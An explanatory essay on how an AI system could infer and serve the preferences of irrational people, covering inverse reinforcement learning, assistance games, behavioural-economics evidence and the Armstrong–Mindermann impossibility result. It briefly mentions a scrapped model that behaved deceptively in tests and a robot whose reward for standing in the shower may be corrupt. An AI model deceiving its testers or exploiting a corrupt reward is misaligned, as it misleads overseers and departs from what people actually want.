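# Human irrationality and beneficial AI: inferring and serving the preferences of imperfect decision-makers

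## What it would take for an AI to benefit imperfect decision-makers

An AI system meant to help someone who smokes every day but wants to quit has to infer what they want, mostly from what they do. It might conclude that they like smoking and order more cigarettes before the packet runs out. It might instead conclude that they keep failing at something they care about, and help them stop. Researchers who want AI to benefit people face this choice everywhere, because people contradict themselves, repeat their mistakes and cannot work out the consequences of most of what they do.

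*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that predicts a cigarette at eleven every morning will nearly always be right, but it may still fail to identify what the person values. The same problem arises in another of the paper's examples, a social networking site that chooses stories and adverts based on a user's past behaviour, because what people will click on can differ from what they would want to see.

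### Terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option or outcome over another. A smoker, for example, might rank a life without cigarettes above a life with them. A *utility function* puts such rankings on a numerical scale, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A *reward function* is a utility function given step by step, with a number for each action in each situation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the difference in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with the example of someone enjoying a garden. Smelling a rose brings a positive reward and pricking a finger a negative one, but the utility of being in the garden depends on everything that comes afterwards, which might be a wedding or a long prison sentence. Similarly, a cigarette can bring a positive reward within a minute, but the later rewards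 are mostly negative and make smoking the worse course overall.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Part of the smoker's policy is to light a cigarette at eleven if a packet is within reach. The *planner* is the process, including its errors, that turns the smoker's reward function into a policy. A flawless planner would turn a reward function that favours quitting into a policy of not smoking, but the smoker's planner gives too much weight to the next few minutes and produces a policy of smoking.

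*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards through this chain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and learns a policy, whereas an IRL algorithm observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm has to assume something about the planner, which cannot be identified from behaviour alone. If it assumes a flawless planner, it will infer that the smoker's reward function favours smoking.

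### Russell's three principles

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell based a proposal for safe AI on this kind of inference. He argues against what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it, because people cannot write down their objectives completely. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport no longer wants to go there if the hospital calls about an injured child, and nobody lists all such exceptions in advance.

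He replaces the standard model with three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. A machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean rankings of whole futures, including uncertain ones. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) also defines "behaviour" broadly, to include inaction, commands, requests, artefacts and social structures as well as choices. The smoker's behaviour therefore includes saying "I want to quit" as well as booking an appointment at a clinic and not turning up. The second principle, that the machine is uncertain of its objective, is the one that changes how it acts. A machine has no reason to ask permission if it is certain of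 its objective, but uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and to accept correction.

Russell does not expect the uncertainty to go away. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that people do not fully know their own preferences. His example was the durian fruit, which some people love and others find disgusting, and which he had never tried. In October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had shown deceptive behaviour in tests, The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said in that interview that machines that know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal. He also regretted having brought the term "alignment" into use in 2014.

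The three principles can be formalized as an *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest version has two players, a person and a machine. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the same reward, so the machine can do well only by doing well for the person. The machine starts with a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have and updates it as the two interact. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches the person. In an assistance game, the person can also act to inform the machine, for instance by explaining how to make coffee and showing where the spare packet is, and the machine can ask questions or try the task under guidance.

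Russell uses "knows" to mean only that the person *acts as if* they knew the reward function, much as people can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule. The smoker does not know the reward function even in this sense, since they do not act as if quitting scored higher. Researchers have extended the basic game to people who choose imperfectly and to people who do not know their own preferences, and a machine would need such extensions to help the smoker.

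### Russell on human irrationality

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell calls people "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited". His favourite illustration is a lost game of chess, in which the loser unintentionally made a move that allowed a forced defeat. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser preferred to lose. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell made the same point about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee surely wanted to win but could not calculate the winning moves.

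In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell explains that finding the best action is in many situations computationally intractable. An exact answer could take billions of years of computing, so neither a more talented person nor a machine could find it. People cope by organising what they do into hierarchies. Someone writing a book is typing a letter of a word in a sentence in a chapter, and considers almost none of the other things they could be doing. AlphaGo can look about fifty moves ahead. If each move were a command to a muscle, fifty moves would cover roughly a tenth of a second, whereas a doctorate takes about a trillion such commands.

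People act within a hierarchy of commitments, and an observer who sees an act without those commitments will misread the preferences behind it. Russell asks why he goes on answering an interviewer's questions when he could take out his phone and trade stocks. He does so because he had agreed to the interview, and he had agreed because he had written a book. Russell considers acting within such a hierarchy the largest human departure from rationality, larger than more obvious failings such as short-sightedness, weakness of will, or losing one's temper and regretting it. In his slides for a talk that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, he adds preferences that depend on memory and preferences that adapt to circumstances.

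He still thinks a machine can recover preferences from behaviour, provided it assumes what he calls minimal rationality, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. This works well for the chess player, since a machine can check whether the player takes a win that is one move away.

The computational limits that Russell stresses most do not explain why a smoker who wants to quit still lights a cigarette, because that choice takes no long calculation. To help the smoker, a machine would also need a model of weak will, and a basis for discounting the choice to smoke rather than the stated wish to quit.

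### The argument in steps

Put together, these points make an argument for why human irrationality is a problem for beneficial AI:

1. To benefit a person, a machine must satisfy that person's preferences.
2. Its main evidence of those preferences is the person's behaviour, including what they say.
3. People's behaviour is inconsistent, biased and limited by how much they can compute.
4. So a machine that takes behaviour at face value will serve people badly.

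The step from 3 to 4 needs support, because if people erred purely at random, and not too often, their most frequent choice over many observations would still be the one they preferred. Evans and colleagues argue that human errors are more systematic than that. False beliefs and a weakness for immediate pleasures produce the same mistake again and again, and a machine that treats the mistake as noise may infer that the person never preferred the neglected option. More data of the same kind would only strengthen that inference. The conclusion holds most strongly where people repeat harmful mistakes. A machine that takes a diner's choice of ham and cheese over bubblegum and pineapple at face value will probably do no harm.

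A machine should ask people what they want, but this doesn't refute premise 2, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. The smoker may have been promising to quit for years, and the machine still has to decide how much weight to give the promise against the smoking.

Premise 1 is the most contested. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that people approximately maximise expected utility. It argues for alternatives that allow for limited cognition, for values that share no common scale, and for preferences that people construct rather than already have. If that is right, taking behaviour at face value is still a mistake, but correcting for people's errors would not be enough, because even a perfect record of someone's preferences might leave out part of what matters to them.

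### The evidence problem and the target problem

Two difficulties run together in premise 3, and they call for different remedies.

In the *evidence problem*, a person has settled preferences, but their behaviour doesn't accurately reflect them. The chess player wants to win but plays a losing move. The machine can be right or wrong about what the person prefers, and it can get closer with more varied observations, questions, or a better model of how people plan. Cases where people don't know their own tastes usually belong here too. Russell's reaction to durian may be definite, and one bite would reveal it.

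In the *target problem*, there may be no single coherent set of preferences to find. The clearest case is circular preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, also prefers sausage to pineapple. Someone who instead prefers sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple would pay a little for each swap and end up with the pizza they started with, having paid three times. No utility function fits them, because plain pizza would have to score higher than itself. On Mindscape, Russell concedes that no machine could satisfy such a person, but says it could at least make sure they get some pizza, which they probably prefer to starving. A machine could still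 help in this way because people whose preferences are incoherent in one area can have clear preferences in another.

The target problem also arises in a more ordinary way, when preferences change over time. If what a person wants for tomorrow differs from what they will want when tomorrow comes, the machine must choose which preference to serve. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he sees two major challenges. People's behaviour is so far from rational that their underlying preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and their preferences change. The first is roughly a problem of inference and the second a problem of target. He regards the gap between an idealised person with stable, consistent preferences and actual people as probably the hardest conceptual part of his programme. He also reads the experiments on choices about money as showing that people rank outcomes fairly consistently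 even though they break other axioms. If he is right, the target problem arises in some cases but not others.

The smoker could be an example of either problem. At breakfast they rank quitting above smoking, and at eleven they rank smoking a cigarette above going without. Perhaps the breakfast ranking is what they really want and the cigarette is a lapse, in which case a better model of the planner would help. Or perhaps neither ranking is more truly theirs. Then someone has to decide which ranking should count, and observing more of the smoker's behavior won't settle that question.

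### A first model of human error

Most methods for the evidence problem start from the idea that people choose well apart from random noise. The usual formula is the *Boltzmann* model, also known as softmax:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is its exp(β × utility) divided by the sum of exp(β × utility) over all options. β is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever its utility. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1, and the person approaches a perfect maximiser. In between, better options are more likely but not certain. With two options one unit of utility apart, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3.

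Suppose the smoker lights up on 95 mornings out of 100, and a machine fits the Boltzmann model to the choice between smoking and abstaining. The fit requires β times the utility advantage of smoking to equal the natural logarithm of 95/5, which is about 2.9. With β = 3, smoking comes out about one unit better than abstaining. With β = 0.3, which describes a much more erratic person, it comes out about ten units better. The less reliable the machine assumes the smoker to be, the stronger the liking for smoking it must infer, because only a strong liking could make an erratic person smoke so regularly. No positive β allows it to infer from these mornings that the smoker would rather abstain, since the model always makes the better option more probable. The model can therefore explain occasional mistakes, but not a habit of choosing the worse option most of the time. It also assigns the person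 one fixed utility function, so it cannot represent a smoker who ranks the options differently at breakfast and at eleven.

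## How people's choices are inconsistent, biased and computationally limited

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random slips, which average out over enough observations. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have documented many choices that don't fit this model. People rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked, repeatedly err in the same direction, and face everyday problems too large to solve exactly.

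### Preference reversals

If a person has a utility function, it shouldn't matter whether they choose between two options or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

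The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the long shot. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet, and 144 never did.

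These first bets were imaginary, so carelessness might have contributed. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave every answer three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. Six still reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The same researchers later found reversals among experienced gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Random error can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it. The model fits the data best when it predicts equally common reversals in both directions, but in the first experiment the expected reversal occurred in 42.5% of cases and the opposite one in 3.1%. The Boltzmann model has the same problem, because with one utility function, the bet a student usually chooses should also be the one they usually price higher.

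Their own explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. The students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average value and the safe bets 7 cents below. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) also traced the effect mainly to overpriced long shots, and concluded that violations of transitivity could not adequately explain it.

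Neither ranking is obviously the real one. A machine would infer that a student preferred the long shot if it learned from his prices, and the opposite if it learned from his choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic drew the general conclusion that we should be suspicious of utility functions inferred from either prices or choices.

### Intransitive choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people's choices were inconsistent with one another. He used five gambles, running in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as slices of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who does this will prefer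 each gamble to the next, but prefer the last to the first.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. For six of the eight, the majority choices were circular. One student chose each gamble over the next one 75 to 85% of the time, but the first over the last only 15% of the time. When Tversky interviewed the students, they were almost certain their choices had been transitive.

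He thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible, then a radio, then power brakes, and ends up with a $2,593 car. The buyer may then prefer the basic model, because the extras together are not worth $504 to them.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that a person's majority choices can form a cycle without showing that their preferences are circular. In its hypothetical example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. In each pairing, she chooses one place two thirds of the time: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking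 is transitive each day but varies from day to day.

Such variation has limits, which makes the idea testable. If a person always has some transitive ranking in mind, however much it changes, their choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. For the adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, would score 1.1 and break the rule. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one broke it to a statistically significant degree. They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. One student broke the rule significantly, in two of the sets, which is no more than chance would produce across 54 tests.

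Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, which had 116 participants in all. For 35% of them, they found strong statistical support for a model that predicts circular majorities. This doesn't resolve the point about the adviser, whose majorities are circular too. For 23%, the best-supported model also broke the stricter rule that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed. So some people probably do have circular preferences over gambles designed to produce them, but these results don't show that most people's preferences are circular most of the time.

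The adviser's case also shows how easily a machine could confuse the target problem with the evidence problem. If it didn't have her timetable, it might conclude that she has no coherent preferences, when it is only missing a fact about where she teaches.

### Money pumps

The pizza buyer in the previous section paid for three swaps and ended with the pizza they started with. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and many take it as proof that circular preferences are irrational.

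Lichtenstein and Slovic published the transcript of an interview in which Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student. The student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401. He was now 149 points poorer and held no bet, and she could start again. He saw the point and laughed, but he couldn't honestly say that he would be happier with the long shot, or that the long shot was worth less than 400 points to him. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after they saw the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

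One reply is that a person who foresees the money pump can avoid it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers less sugar in their coffee when they can't taste the difference. They can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, but they can tell one from three, and then they prefer three. They have a cup with one lump, and a trader plans to offer to swap it for a cup with three, then the three for two, and finally the two for one, plus a small fee. The coffee drinker can work backwards. They know they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with one lump and less money. They would rather have three lumps, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and pay nothing.

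The trader can get round this by asking for the fee first:

1. Pay a small fee and keep the one-lump cup.
2. If the coffee drinker refuses, swap the cup for two lumps.
3. If they refuse again, swap it for three lumps.

At the third offer, they would take three lumps over one. The second offer is therefore, in effect, a choice between two lumps and three, and they would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between two lumps and one lump minus the fee. They prefer one lump minus the fee, so they pay for a cup they already had, even though they know the trader's plan.

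Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain why the order of offers matters. Earlier pumps of this kind assumed that people would go on trusting their own rationality even after an irrational move. Their pump doesn't need that assumption, because each recommended choice ends the trading. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, modifies the standard case differently to answer the same objection, that people who foresee the exploitation would refuse to trade.

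A more practical reply is that people rarely meet such a trader. Tversky doubted that his students were irrational, because comparing gambles one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer. People who choose this way rely on their options not being arranged to exploit them. That is reasonable when they buy coffee, but less so when they deal with software that has learned its customers' shortcuts and profits from them.

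### Framing and loss aversion

A *systematic bias* pushes choices in a predictable direction, whereas inconsistency on its own need not favour either option. The best-known examples of such biases come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) describes an experiment in which students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths instead of the number of lives saved. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group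 chose the certain programme. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half the original size.

The wording matters partly because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups had the same choice of final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain option, and in the second 31% did. No utility function that scores only the final amounts can produce both results.

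*Loss aversion* is the related finding that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In a 1992 study of 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the median student gave losses about 2.25 times as much weight as gains. A bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 gains $25 on average, but someone who multiplies losses by 2.25 (and otherwise values each dollar equally) scores it at 75 − 112.5 = −37.5 and turns it down. They would accept only if the prize were above $225.

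Loss aversion is less clearly a mistake. Someone who turns the bet down may be misjudging how much the loss would bother them, or may be judging it correctly. A helpful machine should correct for loss aversion in the first case and respect it in the second. Changing one's choice in the disease problem looks more like an error, since the outcomes are the same under either description. But this effect also means that a machine can't settle what people prefer just by asking them, because the wording of the question may influence their answer.

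### Hyperbolic discounting

People also value rewards less the longer they have to wait for them. This needn't make their choices inconsistent. If someone multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for every day of delay, they will prefer $100 now (worth 100) to $110 tomorrow (worth 99). They will also prefer $100 in 30 days (worth 4.24) to $110 in 31 days (worth 4.20). Adding the same delay to both options shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the ranking never changes. Economists call this exponential discounting.

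*Hyperbolic discounting* is steep at first and shallow later. A simple version multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + days of delay):

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |

A month ahead, this person plans to wait the extra day for $110. Nine days before the first payment, both options have a discounted value of 10, and after that the person prefers the $100. The passage of time alone has reversed their preference, just as the smoker can rank quitting first at breakfast and a cigarette first at eleven.

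The weights in the table are far steeper than people's usually are, but there is evidence for their general shape. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, whereas exponential discounting would give the same rate each time. The answers fit hyperbolic discounting, but the sums were imaginary, and people may demand more for a delay because they doubt that the money will come. The study also didn't test whether people change their minds as a payment approaches.

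A machine that assumes exponential discounting cannot represent someone who plans to wait and then doesn't. Methods for inferring what such a person wants have to model how that person discounts future rewards.

### Limited computation

Even a person with consistent preferences and no biases would have to find the best option before choosing it. Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people can't list every option, work out the consequences of each and pick the best, which is what economic theory required. He proposed that they instead set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers it, without working out the probability of every later offer. Simon called this *satisficing*, and he called rational behaviour within such limits *bounded rationality*.

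People run into computational limits even in ordinary problems. Someone looking for the shortest round trip from home through nine shops has 181,440 routes to compare. With 19 shops there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. Clever algorithms are much faster than checking every route, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. A shopper choosing which of 30 items to buy on a fixed budget faces about a billion possible baskets.

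People may find it hard to work out their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of a person who prefers road networks that allow a round trip below a certain cost. The preference is definite, but finding out whether a given network satisfies it could take an enormous calculation.

Simon's idea leaves open which shortcuts people will use. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed an answer in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). A person is *resource-rational* if they use the best mental procedure available to them once the cost of thinking counts:

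best procedure = the h that maximises E[utility of the choice that h leads to] − E[cost of running h]

Here h ranges over the procedures that the person's mind can run, and E is the expected value. Suppose a diner has a menu of 40 dishes. Reading all of it gives a lunch worth 10 on average but takes time and effort worth 4. Taking the first dish that looks good gives a lunch worth 8 and takes time and effort worth 1. The second procedure has the higher net value, 7 rather than 6, so the resource-rational diner will often miss the best dish.

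*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several apparent flaws that researchers have explained as resource-rational, meaning sensible given limited time and mental effort. Habits reduce the need for planning when time is short, and people can overweight extreme events because they make sensible use of a small number of mental samples. This theory is useful to a machine because one principle predicts many different errors. It also gives a reason to put more weight on decisions that someone has thought about for longer. However, nobody observes the effort of thinking directly. If researchers can assume whatever level of effort fits the behaviour, almost any behaviour will count as resource-rational, so the theory needs independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes.

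### Are the biases really errors?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many so-called biases are sensible rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, which look bad only because researchers judge them by the wrong standard. He considers a rule good if it works in the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys the axioms of decision theory. One of his favourite examples is dividing savings equally among the available funds. In 2009 the economists DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated models on seven sets of financial data, and none of the models beat it consistently. These models had to estimate many quantities from limited data, and the errors in those estimates cancelled out the models' advantage.

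A similar defence exists for framing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean at least 200. In a 1995 study by Anton Kühberger, the framing effect disappeared when the descriptions stated both parts of the outcome. People who respond to wording may therefore be picking up information that a speaker's choice of words usually carries. This defence doesn't cover the reversal experiments, because the students saw the full odds both times.

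If Gigerenzer is right, a machine should be slower to treat people as foolish, but it still can't infer their preferences directly from their behaviour. Suppose an employee splits her pension equally among whatever funds her employer offers. If the employer offers four share funds and one bond fund, she puts 80% into shares. If it offers one share fund and four bond funds, she puts 20% into shares. A machine that assumed she had weighed the risks would conclude that she was bold in the first case and cautious in the second. Her rule may be reasonable, but the split mostly reflects which funds her employer offers.

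### Constructed preferences

Paul Slovic, who had run the reversal experiments with Lichtenstein, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ranking in mind until someone asks, and that they then construct one on the spot, which depends partly on how they were asked. The discussion so far has mostly assumed instead that people already have a ranking, which their behaviour reflects poorly.

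In a 1988 study by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people's preferences between two road safety programmes depended on how they were asked. One programme would cost $55 million a year and bring annual deaths down to 500, and the other would cost $12 million and bring them down to 570. When people chose between the two, 67% took the expensive one. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would prefer the expensive programme at its actual cost. Choosing seems to draw attention to the more important feature, here lives, while filling in a number makes people trade lives against money.

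Similarly, one of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed said his view of what the long shot was worth changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

If Slovic is right, some reversals belong to the target problem. Asking about the safety programmes in more ways would not uncover people's true ranking of them, because people had no ranking until they were asked. But people don't construct every preference when asked. Nobody in that study would have preferred a programme that cost more and saved fewer lives, and a machine could safely rely on that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that the machine should also look at the reasons and values from which people construct their preferences.

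### Incomplete preferences

A person may also think hard about two options and still not rank them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who can stay in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They might prefer neither option and yet not regard the two as equally good, in which case their preferences are *incomplete*.

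A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from indifference. If the person valued the two countries equally, an extra $50 for moving should decide it, so someone who is still torn wasn't indifferent.

Completeness is one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so no single utility function exactly represents a person with incomplete preferences. Whether such a person is irrational is disputed. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends a money-pump argument that incomplete preferences are irrational. Suppose someone can't rank staying against moving, with or without an extra $50. They might swap an offer to move with the $50 for staying, and then swap staying for an offer to move without it. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a worse offer than the one they started with.

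Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that such a person can protect themselves by following a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the move with $50, they refuse the move without it. The policy never requires them to act against a preference. Gustafsson's arguments assume that only the options still available should affect what is rational now, and Thornley's policy breaks that assumption because it also depends on past options. The disagreement is largely about whether it is legitimate to take past options into account. This seems a modest thing to allow, since people commonly refuse a deal because they have already passed up a better one.

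Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person with incomplete preferences will appear less than fully rational to a machine when they must choose between options they can't compare. They may pick at random, and so contradict themselves when given the same pair on different days. This can happen whenever a system requires a choice, including when annotators compare two answers from a language model.

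The Boltzmann model would misrepresent the would-be emigrant in this way. If they leaned towards staying on half the days and moving on the other half, the model would either assign the two options equal utility or treat the person's choices as random (β = 0). With equal utilities and a high β, it would predict that the extra $50 would be enough to make them leave the country. Letting the person answer "I can't compare these" would avoid that mistake, but the machine would then need another basis for deciding how to help them.

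## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Even if a person has settled preferences and a machine has observed them for long enough to predict everything they will do, the machine can't tell from their behaviour alone what they want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The machine also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

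### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a planner p that can turn any reward function into a policy. All of the person's rationality, and all of their biases, are in the planner. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

The machine is given π and has to infer p and R. A pair (p, R) that satisfies the equation is *compatible* with the person's behaviour. The paper assumes that the machine has all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer has that much data, but the assumption is useful because a machine with less data could not infer any more about p and R.

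The trouble is that there is one equation and two unknowns, as if someone had to find two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten. The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any reward function R, and let p be the planner that turns every reward function into π.
2. Then p(R) = π.

This planner describes someone who would behave the same way whatever they wanted. Nobody thinks people are like that, but their behaviour doesn't rule it out. To infer anything about R, the machine has to exclude some planners on grounds other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

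### A doughnut at a fork

Someone comes to a fork in a path. There is a doughnut on the left and nothing on the right. They go left and eat the doughnut. Here are four explanations, all compatible with what they did:

| Person | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner | How to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational doughnut-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Bring doughnuts |
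| Anti-rational doughnut-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Remove doughnuts |
| Someone who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards | Nothing helps or harms |
| Weak-willed dieter | 4 now, −6 later | 0 | Halves later rewards, then picks the highest total | Steer them right |

The dieter's planner scores the doughnut at 4 − 3 = 1 and takes it, although the true total is −2. A friend might explain the choice this way. The other three explanations are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, and anyone can construct them for any policy. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward. The second puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The third sets all rewards to zero, and its planner follows the policy regardless of reward.

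Watching the person at more forks doesn't help, because all three explanations can be revised to fit the new choices. A researcher could move the doughnut to the right, charge for it or put it at the top of a hill. If the person refuses doughnuts before lunch, the first explanation becomes that the person loves doughnuts only after lunch, and the other two change to match.

A comment on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. A machine might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and drinks it only because of some limitation or mistake. It might similarly conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since someone who tried it would probably go on to behave as if they wanted it. Each theory can predict people's behaviour exactly if the machine pairs it with a suitable model of their irrationality.

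### How badly the machine could do

If the machine can't find the right reward function, it might look for a safe course of action that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A second theorem limits how safe any such course can be, as measured by *regret*, the reward that a course of action loses compared with the best one available.

For a given reward function R, let M be the most reward the machine could bring the person, m the least, and G the reward from its chosen course of action.

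- If the person's reward function is R, the machine's regret is M − G.
- If it is −R, the best outcome has become the worst and the regret is G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible course. At least one of them must therefore be half of that or more. The machine can't rule out either R or −R, because both are compatible with what it has seen. Taking the R for which M − m is largest gives the general bound:

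worst-case regret of any course ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst course

In the doughnut example, suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong action 0. A machine that always brings doughnuts risks a regret of 1, and so does one that always removes them. The machine can minimise its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives an expected regret of ½ whichever action is right. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has any reward. An agent that doesn't know which can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value.

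Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues first proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for a machine whose reward signal may be false. In their example, a household robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve them best. A NIPS 2018 reviewer thought this step added little to the earlier theorem and considered the paper's later argument about simplicity its main contribution.

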